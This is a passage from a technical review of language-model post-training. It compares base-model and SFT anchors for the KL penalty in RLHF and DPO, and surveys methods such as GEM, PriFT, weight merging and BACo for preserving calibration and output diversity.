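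That holds only if the policy already assigns the two responses about equal probability. In an ordinary run the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, so z is zero for every pair, and the first update is as strong for rare responses as for common ones. The update weakens as the policy moves away from the anchor. Suppose the anchor makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one. When the policy reaches equal probabilities for the two, z is 6.9β, and the update has two-thirds of its initial strength at β = 0.1 but only 0.2 percent at β = 1.

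So a poor anchor doesn't prevent DPO from starting, but with a large β, training may stall before the policy favours the preferred response. Measurements by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. For the Mistral model at β = 0.1, the change in probability relative to the anchor favoured the preferred response in 71.8 percent of held-out pairs, but the policy gave that response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 49.5 percent. At β = 0.01, the figures were 75.1 and 60.5 percent.

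The objection would matter from the first step in a run that started from an SFT model and anchored to its base model. z would begin at β times the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards from SFT, so any advantage SFT had already given the preferred response would count as progress. At β = 0.1, the first update would be a third weaker than usual if SFT had made the preferred response's odds over the rejected one 1,000 times better, and a third stronger if SFT had made them 1,000 times worse. A base anchor would therefore concentrate training on pairs where SFT had moved against the raters' preferences.

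### An anchor that lacks a behaviour

Cha and Cho experimented with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. They compared aligning the small model after distillation with aligning the larger model first and then distilling it. In each case, the model about to be aligned was both the starting point and the anchor.

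Their simplest test used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight equally likely clusters. A model with six clusters learned from samples of this distribution, and a smaller model with three or four clusters learned from the six-cluster model. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Before any alignment, the six-cluster model placed more than twice as many samples in the region of highest reward as the three-cluster model did.

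Across 20 random seeds with PPO, GRPO and DPO, aligning the fuller model first earned more reward and came closer to the chosen cluster in nearly every setting. More training didn't make up the smaller model's shortfall. With β at 1 or above, the smaller model sometimes covered the whole distribution better by spreading its probability widely, but it still missed the chosen cluster.

This supports the idea that a policy has difficulty learning what its anchor lacks, but the starting point may be the cause instead. The experiments changed the anchor and the starting point together, along with the number of clusters, so they can't separate the two effects.

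The language-model version has the same limitation. The fuller anchor was a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters, and the narrower anchor was a distilled model with 135 million. Aligning the larger model first again gave higher reward. It also gave better coverage of the original distribution under PPO, but slightly worse coverage under DPO. These results come from three seeds and a single prompt, the word "The".

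The reward also makes this a weak test of rare behaviours. It came from another distilled model, which was trained on text sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and so scored typical text higher. The fuller anchor was not a base model in the usual sense, and the narrower one was not an SFT model trained on demonstrations, so the results apply to the choice between base and SFT anchors only if SFT removes behaviours in a similar way.

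Cha and Cho also had to stop training early to keep their models varied. With PPO, the spread of rewards eventually fell sharply, and the policy began to repeat a few high-scoring sentences. The KL coefficient, β, was 0.7, which is small relative to rewards that ranged up to about 8.5. At that β, a reward advantage of 5 multiplies a response's odds in the target distribution by about 1,300.

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on preference data collected for a different family of models. In one run, their "base" checkpoint was both the starting point and the anchor. In another, they first fine-tuned that checkpoint on the preferred responses and used the result in both roles. The fine-tuned version trained more smoothly and reached a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the preference pairs. Because the starting point and the anchor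 changed together, the comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect.

However, the checkpoint was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. DPO also computes loss and accuracy relative to the anchor, so runs with different anchors aren't measured on the same scale. The result does suggest that an anchor suits DPO better when it resembles the source of the preference data, but it provides no evidence about calibration or diversity.

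### Changing the starting point

A base model can quickly lose its higher entropy during reinforcement learning. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on science and mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, once from the base model and once from an SFT version. Entropy started near 2.0 for the base model and near 0.30 for the SFT model. The run from the base model lost most of its entropy in the first 20 steps, then settled below 0.10 and ended lower than the run from the SFT model.

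Starting from the base model gave no advantage in accuracy either. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, reinforcement learning from the base model reached 42.9 percent, SFT alone reached 46.8 percent, and SFT on the easier problems followed by reinforcement learning on the harder ones reached 50.0 percent.

Hu, Wang and colleagues include a KL term in their objective but don't report its coefficient, so it is unclear whether an anchor played any part. If the coefficient was zero, as in many recent recipes, the two runs had different starting points and no anchor. If it was positive, each run probably had its own starting model as the anchor.

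The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity after reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 figure compares the meaning of finished responses, mostly on tasks that the reward didn't cover, while *DeReason* tracks uncertainty about tokens during training on the rewarded problems. Training can remove most of a policy's uncertainty about tokens in physics solutions without changing the stories it writes much.

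The length of SFT affects how narrow a starting point it produces. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning.

| SFT | Token entropy | Right on one attempt | Right on at least one of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

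The longest training slightly improved the first attempt but made further attempts less useful. A four-way test with only the most heavily trained checkpoint would exaggerate the advantage of starting from, or anchoring to, the base model. Repeating the test with a lightly trained SFT model would be better.

For creative writing, a starting point between the base and tuned models has worked well. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model further on fiction. They then added 60 percent of the weight difference between Meta's instruction-tuned model and the original base model. Next, they applied reinforcement learning with a reward for complete, relevant stories that differed in genre, tone, style and names. For comparison, they applied the same reinforcement learning to the instruction-tuned model.

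| Model | Quality | Diversity reward | Distance between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| Instruction-tuned, after reinforcement learning | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Partly restored base | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Partly restored base, after reinforcement learning | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

After reinforcement learning, the two models were almost equal in quality, but the one that started nearer the base model was much more diverse. This is about as close as published work comes to a comparison at matched quality. Stories that people wrote for the same prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.297, and even the more diverse model reached only about three-quarters of that.

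Some unknown part of the gain comes from the extra training on fiction, which the instruction-tuned model didn't receive. The reward also directly encouraged diversity, so the experiment shows how much variety a policy can gain from each starting point, not how much it would keep under an ordinary reward.

The anchor changed with the starting point, as usual. But the KL coefficient was 0.001, while rewards ranged from −1 to 2. With a penalty this weak, the starting point probably caused most of the effect.

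When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos restored 40 percent or less of the instruction tuning, the policy started too close to the base model. It either never reached the quality threshold or couldn't stay above it, so it never trained steadily for diversity. Restoring 50 to 90 percent worked. With full restoration, quality was high from the start, but the policy had too little variety left for the reward to build on. This suggests that developers needn't start from either of the two published models.

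### Changing the strength of the penalty

Experiments on β are more common than experiments on the anchor, and they generally show that a stronger penalty preserves more diversity but lowers reward somewhat. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered alignment scores. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 had a smaller effect. The paper cites Kirk and colleagues for the point that the KL divergence strongly affects the balance between diversity and alignment. For calibration, the main evidence is still Wang and colleagues' comparison of β values, which concerned predictions of human preferences.

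These sweeps are poor evidence about which anchor to use because, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out, β sets both how much the anchor counts and how sharply the policy favours the majority's choice. A larger β would reduce this sharpening with any anchor, so if diversity rises with β, the anchor's contents may not be the reason. If the anchor is itself narrow, a larger β weakens the reward's sharpening but also pulls the policy towards a narrow distribution, so diversity could rise or fall.

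In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models are steerable, meaning that they can follow instructions to answer from either end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. This is more demanding than giving varied answers by default. They used a benchmark of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a dimension. They trained models towards one end, then told them to answer from the other.

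Their RLHF runs used Llama 3.1 with KL coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.001, and their DPO runs used GPT-4.1 mini with coefficients from 2 down to 0.05. (Their β is the reciprocal of the usual one, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.) With both methods, a weaker penalty left models less steerable after the same number of training steps. In the worst cases, models chose the trained side whatever they were told.

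This is stronger evidence of lost variety than a narrow default, because a user can't recover the other answer just by asking for it. But "base model" in the study means the model that training starts from, and GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant. The result shows that staying close to the starting model preserves some of its flexibility, but it doesn't test whether a pretrained model would be a better anchor. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and in RLHF the penalty covered only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, not the model's behaviour in general.

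Dierking and colleagues also found that the lost ability to take the opposite side was easy to restore. Models that failed to take that side usually also failed to recognise which answer belonged to it. The team took Llama models that SFT had left with almost no steerability and trained them briefly to match answers to descriptions of each side. Steerability rose to over 90 percent, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. A stronger penalty may therefore be unnecessary if the aim is only to keep other viewpoints available on request.

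### What a base anchor would cost

A base model often continues a request instead of answering it, so a policy anchored to it is penalized just for behaving like an assistant. Suppose the base model answers a request only one time in 20. A policy that always answers, but otherwise keeps the base model's wording, has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, from the base model. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.06 in reward, which is negligible.

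Tone and layout can add a much larger KL penalty, because they affect the whole response. If an assistant's style adds 0.1 nats of divergence per token, a 200-token response accumulates 20 nats. The penalty is then 0.4 at β = 0.02 and 10 at β = 0.5. A reward gap of 0.4 corresponds to raters preferring one response about 60 percent of the time, and a penalty of 10 would outweigh nearly any preference. Developers could lower β to allow the assistant's style, but that would weaken the protection they wanted from the base anchor.

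Learning a format also takes training time. When Yu and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO without changing the anchor, the loss fell quickly, slowed, then fell quickly again. They suggest that the model had to resolve format differences before it could learn from the preferences. This is only their interpretation of a training curve, but a base model would have more format to learn than the instruction-tuned model they used. Starting from an SFT model would avoid this delay, but the KL penalty would still apply.

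A penalty that exists before training starts can also encourage very short answers. *SALSA* (2024) reports this for an anchor made by averaging the weights of two SFT models. With a high KL coefficient, response length tended towards zero, because an empty response contains no tokens on which the policy and anchor can disagree. Strictly, the penalty should still count the decision to stop immediately. If the anchor stops immediately one time in 1,000, the penalty is 6.9 nats, well below the 20 nats in the example above.

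*SALSA*'s baseline, which used the ordinary anchor, worked best at a KL coefficient of 0.2, whereas runs with the averaged anchor used 0.01. The coefficients probably differ because a policy that starts as a copy of its anchor has no KL penalty at first. An SFT model is probably further from its base model than from an average of two SFT models, so a base anchor could create a stronger incentive to shorten responses.

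A base anchor can also slow the learning of good behaviour. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses how models learn to find paths between nodes in a network. Without a KL penalty, output diversity fell continuously during training. A penalty towards the model before reinforcement learning preserved some diversity, but it also suppressed valid next steps that were unlikely under that model, which lowered training accuracy. The authors conclude that the penalty helps when the original model is capable and may hinder learning when that model is weak.

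Cha and Cho's argument about missing behaviours therefore also applies to base anchors. A base model may give more probability than an SFT model to unusual plots, but less to politely refusing a dangerous request.

Anchoring to a base model can also make harmful text more likely. Suppose a base model gives a harmful response to some prompt 10 percent of the time and an SFT model does so 0.1 percent of the time. If harmless responses earn 1 more in reward and β is 0.5, the target probability of harm is 1.5 percent with the base anchor and 0.014 percent with the SFT anchor. A larger reward gap reduces both figures, but the odds of harm remain 111 times as high with the base anchor. With the base anchor, developers would therefore need a larger reward gap to reach the same level of safety, and the reward model would have to recognise kinds of harmful text that an SFT model seldom produces.

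### Using two anchors

A developer could try to limit these costs by penalising divergence from both the base and SFT models, which under the usual reverse KL means anchoring to their geometric mean. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also considers the forward KL, for which the equivalent anchor is different. For weights $w_i$ that sum to one,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\pi_i\,\Big\|\,\pi\Bigr)+\text{constant}$$

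so penalising both forward divergences is the same as anchoring to an ordinary average of the two distributions.

The choice between a geometric mean and an ordinary average matters most for responses that SFT has nearly eliminated. If the base model gives a response a probability of 10 percent and the SFT model gives it one in a million, an equally weighted geometric mean gives it about 0.03 percent before rescaling, while an ordinary average gives it 5 percent. The ordinary average keeps more of the base model's variety, including its mistakes. In the earlier example with three good answers and one bad one, it has 2.8 effective answers and gives the bad one 5.5 percent, compared with 2.6 and 3.6 percent for the geometric mean.

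It is hard to find any test of a two-anchor objective on calibration or diversity. InstructGPT came closest by combining an SFT anchor with a pretraining term, which restored the base model's entropy in some of the bias tests.

Dierking and colleagues instead add a second penalty that concerns only the mix of viewpoints. In the usual notation for β, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

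where $p_\pi$ is how often the policy expresses each viewpoint, q is the mix the developer wants and λ is the weight on matching it. The best policy keeps the distribution of responses that ordinary RLHF would produce within each viewpoint and changes only how often each viewpoint appears.

The second penalty still works when β is tiny. Suppose the developer wants two viewpoints to appear equally often, and the best response from one gets a reward 0.2 higher than the best from the other. With λ = 0.1, the less rewarded viewpoint still appears about 12 percent of the time as β approaches zero, whereas it would vanish under the ordinary objective.

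In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 8B SFT model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded a position on one cultural dimension and set a target mix of positions on another. In both settings, the policy learned the rewarded position and moved closer to the target mix. But their practical version pools responses across prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A policy could therefore match the target by always giving an individualist answer to half the questions and a collectivist answer to the rest, so a user who repeated a question would see no variety.

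## Keeping calibration and diversity without changing the anchor

A developer can keep the usual SFT anchor and still try to protect calibration and diversity. Some methods change SFT so that the model loses less of both, which makes it a better anchor. Label smoothing during SFT, for example, helps preserve calibration on multiple-choice tests. Other methods repair the finished model by merging its weights with the base model's or by using the base model to generate some of the words.

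### Changing the SFT loss

Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated token at the expense of every other token. If a demonstration reads "I like coffee", training pushes down "tea" along with the nonsense, and the push ends only when "coffee" reaches 100 percent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a loss called GEM that weakens the push. In ordinary SFT, a rival token loses ground in proportion to its probability f. GEM replaces f with a sharpened version:

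$$q(y)\propto f(y)^{1/\tau},\qquad \tau<1$$

Suppose the demonstrated token has reached 90 percent probability and one other token has the remaining 10 percent. Ordinary SFT pushes the other token down with a weight of 0.10, while GEM with its main setting, τ = 0.7, uses a weight of 0.04.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses, for three epochs.

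| Measure | Ordinary SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, one response | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 responses | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval, one program | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, at least one of 100 programs right | 75.5% | 82.5% |

Single responses were about equally good, and the extra variety helped when a reward model or a test could pick the best of many. The evidence on variety of meaning is weaker because ordinary SFT barely reduced it, as measured by embeddings. Diversity on this measure was 14.2 for the base model with five worked examples in its prompt, 13.9 after ordinary SFT and 15.4 after GEM.

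A later test was less favourable to GEM. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on mathematics with several losses, then trained each resulting model with GRPO. On the Llama model, GEM reduced the overlap between responses from 43.1 to 38.5, but average accuracy after GRPO was 32.7 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for ordinary SFT. On the Qwen model, accuracy was 55.5 percent with GEM and 56.0 percent with ordinary SFT.

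Chen and colleagues criticize GEM for encouraging variety at every position, even where only one token makes sense. Their method adds a penalty that pulls the demonstrated token's probability towards one half, but only at the 30 percent of positions where the model's top two tokens have the lowest combined probability. This method scored 37.7 percent on Llama and 57.2 percent on Qwen. When they applied the penalty at 80 percent of positions, Llama's score fell to 34.2 percent, below ordinary SFT, so a more varied SFT model doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

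### Weighting demonstrations by the pretrained model

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model during SFT itself. Its simplest version multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability under a frozen copy of the pretrained model, so tokens with low probability under the pretrained model change the new model less.

Earlier methods took these weights from the model in training, which creates a feedback loop. Tokens that already have high probability get larger weights, so training raises their probability further. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the weights from the pretrained model instead raised the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning also reached up to 9.6 points higher average accuracy when it started from PriFT models.

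One of the experiments comes close to testing the choice of anchor. The researchers fine-tuned a reference model on varying numbers of medical questions, froze it, and used it to weight tokens when training a new model. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples already made the new model substantially less accurate. These references were trained with one of the self-reinforcing methods, though, and references trained with ordinary SFT did less harm. The experiment also did not use the reference to penalise drift, and it measured accuracy, not calibration or diversity, so the result is suggestive at best for a KL anchor.

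The PriFT paper argues that the method works because training on well-supported tokens distorts the model's knowledge less, but another of its results fits this explanation poorly. Training only on the half of the tokens to which the pretrained model assigned the lowest probabilities gave 35.7 percent accuracy on medical questions, nearly the same as using PriFT's token weights (35.8) and better than training on the likelier half (30.6).

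ECE figures for models trained with GEM or PriFT are hard to find, but the losses suggest what to expect. Suppose demonstrators answer A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise, and the pretrained model assigns the same probabilities. With unlimited data, ordinary SFT would give A a probability of 70 percent. GEM's optimum raises the demonstrators' probabilities to the power τ, which gives A 64 percent after normalization. PriFT's optimum instead multiplies the demonstrators' probabilities by those of the pretrained model, which gives A 84 percent after normalization. GEM's underconfidence might usefully offset the overconfidence caused by repeated passes over a small dataset. PriFT could make a calibrated model overconfident even with perfect training.

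### Separating the subject from the writing

Springer and colleagues divide a response's probability into two parts:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here z is a short list of tags, such as a story's topic, location and characters. R is how often the model chooses each list, and Q is how it writes given that list. Users want SFT to improve Q, but imitating a narrow set of demonstrations also narrows R.

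Annotation-anchored training is meant to change only Q. In the pretraining data, each chunk of text follows tags written by another language model, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. The SFT demonstrations also include tags, but the loss excludes them, so SFT has little direct effect on which subjects the model chooses. To answer a request, the finished model first writes tags and then a response that fits them.

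Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models to test this. The table shows the average entropy of story attributes, which they also measured for Llama and Qwen.

| Parameters | Ordinary base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Annotation-anchored, no tags when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

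At 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85 percent of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, compared with 73 percent at 0.6 billion and 56 percent at 1 billion. Quality hardly suffered. The largest model averaged 62.3 percent on nine knowledge and reasoning tests, against 62.4 percent for ordinary SFT. On GSM8K it scored 36.4 percent, against 35.4 percent for ordinary SFT.

The last column shows that the model has to write the tags to benefit from them. It also has to have learned them in pretraining. Applying the SFT step to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model raised entropy to only 7.06, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. So the method can't restore most of the lost entropy in an SFT model made from an existing base model, and nobody has shown that it works at the size of a commercial assistant.

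Springer and colleagues tested whether narrow demonstrations cause narrow output, which the Olmo 3 results could only suggest. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with each set divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied topics wrote stories on more varied topics. This effect was much weaker in annotation-anchored models.

An annotation-anchored model would also be an unusual KL anchor, because the penalty would cover the tags explicitly:

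$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi(z,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(z,y))=\mathrm{KL}(\pi(z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(z))+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(y\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y\mid z))$$

A developer could give the first term its own, larger coefficient to protect the range of subjects without limiting improvements in the writing. With a single small β, a slightly higher reward for one subject could still crowd out the rest. These experiments ended with SFT, so they don't show how much of the recovered variety would remain after preference optimisation.

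### Merging tuned weights with base weights

Hu and colleagues repair models after all training is over by interpolating between the base and tuned weights, which requires no further training. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, and a higher ToxiGen score means safer output.

| Share of tuned weights | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
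|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

When the tuned model's share is 0.4, the merged model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the tuned model's ECE. But its ECE is still nine times the base model's, and it follows instructions only about half as well as the tuned model. At a share of 0.9, it keeps nearly all of the tuned model's instruction-following ability but loses most of the safety gain.

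With Llama 3.1 8B, merging hurt instruction following instead. At 90 percent tuned weights, the model's ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.064, close to the base model's 0.059, with no loss of accuracy. But its IFEval score fell from 73 to 39 percent, a surprisingly large drop for a 10 percent change in weights. Qwen2.5 1.5B had a similarly abrupt drop on hard mathematics problems, where the tuned model scored 22 percent and every merge scored about 10. The tuned models may have had a different prompt format in these tests, which would exaggerate both the benefits and the drawbacks of merging.

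Hu and colleagues also measured diversity using NoveltyBench, which counts distinct and useful answers to open-ended prompts. Some merges of Gemma 3 12B combined distinctness and usefulness better than interpolating between the base and tuned models' scores would predict. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

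The formula for the target distribution helps to explain why merging costs so much. Suppose a policy has reached its target with an SFT anchor, so that it equals the base model times $e^{s+r/\beta}$, where s is the implicit reward from SFT. Mixing its log-probabilities with the base model's, with weight w on the policy, gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1-w}\,\pi^{\,w}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{\,w(s+r/\beta)}$$

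Merging weights only roughly resembles this mixture, but the formula shows the problem. The mixture weakens everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions and behave safely. Switching to a base anchor would remove s and leave the preference reward at full strength.

### Why a higher temperature often fails

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest remedy for narrow output, but it turned text-davinci-002's responses into nonsense without restoring their variety. To see why, suppose ten tokens fit a context equally well and share 99.9 percent of the probability, while 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent. At a temperature of 1.2, the unsuitable share rises to 1.3 percent. If every position is like this, the chance that a 200-token response contains no unsuitable token falls from 82 to 7 percent. The higher temperature adds no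 variety among the ten good tokens, because they were already equally likely.

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse this in terms of precision (the share of a model's text that is plausible) and recall (the share of plausible text that the model covers). In their simplified case, raising the temperature often increases recall at first, then reduces it below its starting value. Lowering the temperature can raise precision. It is therefore easier to narrow a broad model during sampling than to broaden a narrow one, which is a good reason to preserve diversity during training. When they changed the training loss to favour recall, recall improved in most of their experiments.

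In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid solutions by 87 points for an OLMo model and 91 for gpt-oss-20b. The share didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B, probably because its sampler discards unlikely tokens. Discarding them makes a high temperature safer, but it doesn't restore much variety. On one task, randomising how the problem was presented broadened the range of solutions by 27 to 34 points more than raising the temperature while discarding unlikely tokens.

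Matching entropy isn't enough either. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that OLMo needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that the resulting text was less plausible than the data. Even coherent samples may differ only in wording, because temperature acts on one token at a time and many different sentences can lead to the same event in a story. In conversations between models, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that the discussion generally moved furthest in meaning at intermediate temperatures, and less at the highest.

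Raising the temperature does increase diversity in some settings. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that a higher temperature substantially reduced collapse on survey questions but also produced more invalid answers. Survey questions have a few sensible options, much like the multiple-choice questions on which temperature can repair calibration. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), higher temperatures also made open-ended output more diverse. But having the model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much diversity as having it think in English at 2.0.

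### Letting the base model choose some words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sample from the base and tuned models within a single response. Their method, BACo, chooses which model writes each word. In the best version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes the word if its most likely choice has a probability below a threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

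Ten responses from the Llama 3 8B base model contained 8.1 different meanings on average, with a mean reward-model score of 1.3, while ten from the tuned model contained 2.6 meanings, with a score of 7.6. Wang, Yang and colleagues varied each method's settings and measured the area under the resulting curve of diversity against quality. The table shows this area averaged over three tasks, and a larger area is better.

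| Method | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Tuned model, varying temperature | 0.269 | 0.104 |
| Nudging (tuned model adds words to base model's text) | 0.276 | 0.247 |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 |

For the tuned model, temperature increased diversity of wording much more than diversity of meaning. BACo did better on both. Four expert annotators compared the two on NoveltyBench prompts at nearly equal reward-model scores. They rated BACo's quality at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the tuned model, and judged BACo's responses more diverse 79 percent of the time.

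Much of the benefit seems to come from merely including a base model. On NoveltyBench, switching at random between the base and tuned models scored 0.409 for variety of meaning, and the best switching rule scored 0.452. Pairing two tuned models scored 0.006, but a single tuned model scored 0.128, so the two tuned models may have worked badly together.

BACo requires running two models, and with high thresholds it tends to end responses too early. It also lets a model without safety training write part of the answer. None of its 13 metrics measures calibration, but BACo might improve that too, because on a multiple-choice question where the base model is unsure, the answer would come from the base model's probabilities. The tuned model would still be overconfident on the questions it answers.

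### Which property each method restores

| Method | Stage | Diversity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | SFT | No known result | ECE close to the base model's on some tests |
| GEM | SFT | Higher entropy, small gain by embeddings | No known result |
| PriFT | SFT | More problems solved in 16 attempts | No known result |
| Annotation-anchoring | Pretraining and SFT | 56 to 85% of the gap in stories closed | No known result |
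| Merging with the base model | After training | Better balance with usefulness | Partial repair on Gemma, nearly full on Llama |
| Higher or fitted temperature | Sampling | Unreliable in long text | Often good for multiple choice |
| BACo | Sampling | Clear gain in meaning | No known result |

Merging is the only one of these methods tested for both calibration and diversity in the same model, and it fully restores neither. A developer could combine methods, such as annotation-anchoring for stories and a fitted temperature for multiple-choice answers, but would need to test the combination.

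The SFT methods are compatible with the idea that a policy inherits properties from its anchor, but they weaken the claim that the anchor has to be a base model. An SFT model that keeps the base model's range of subjects could pass that range on to the policy, and it would already be trained to answer requests. However, the GEM and PriFT experiments that continued into reinforcement learning reported only accuracy afterwards, so this inheritance remains untested.

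MARA and the target mix of viewpoints proposed by Dierking and colleagues keep the anchor and change other parts of the objective. Merging and BACo are more direct evidence against the claim that the anchor determines calibration and diversity, because they change a finished model's calibration or diversity regardless of which anchor was used to train it. But both need the base model to restore what tuning removed, so a developer who has discarded it, or who can access the tuned model only through a commercial service, can't use either.

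A developer who has kept the SFT model as well could even approximate a base anchor without retraining. If the policy has reached its target, then

$$\pi\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

which is exactly the target distribution for a base anchor with the same reward and β. Applying the correction token by token would only approximate it, as in the experiments of Mitchell and colleagues, and a policy from a run of ordinary length may be far from its target. Still, measuring ECE and diversity on the corrected model would be a cheap first check on whether a full training run with a base anchor is worth its cost.
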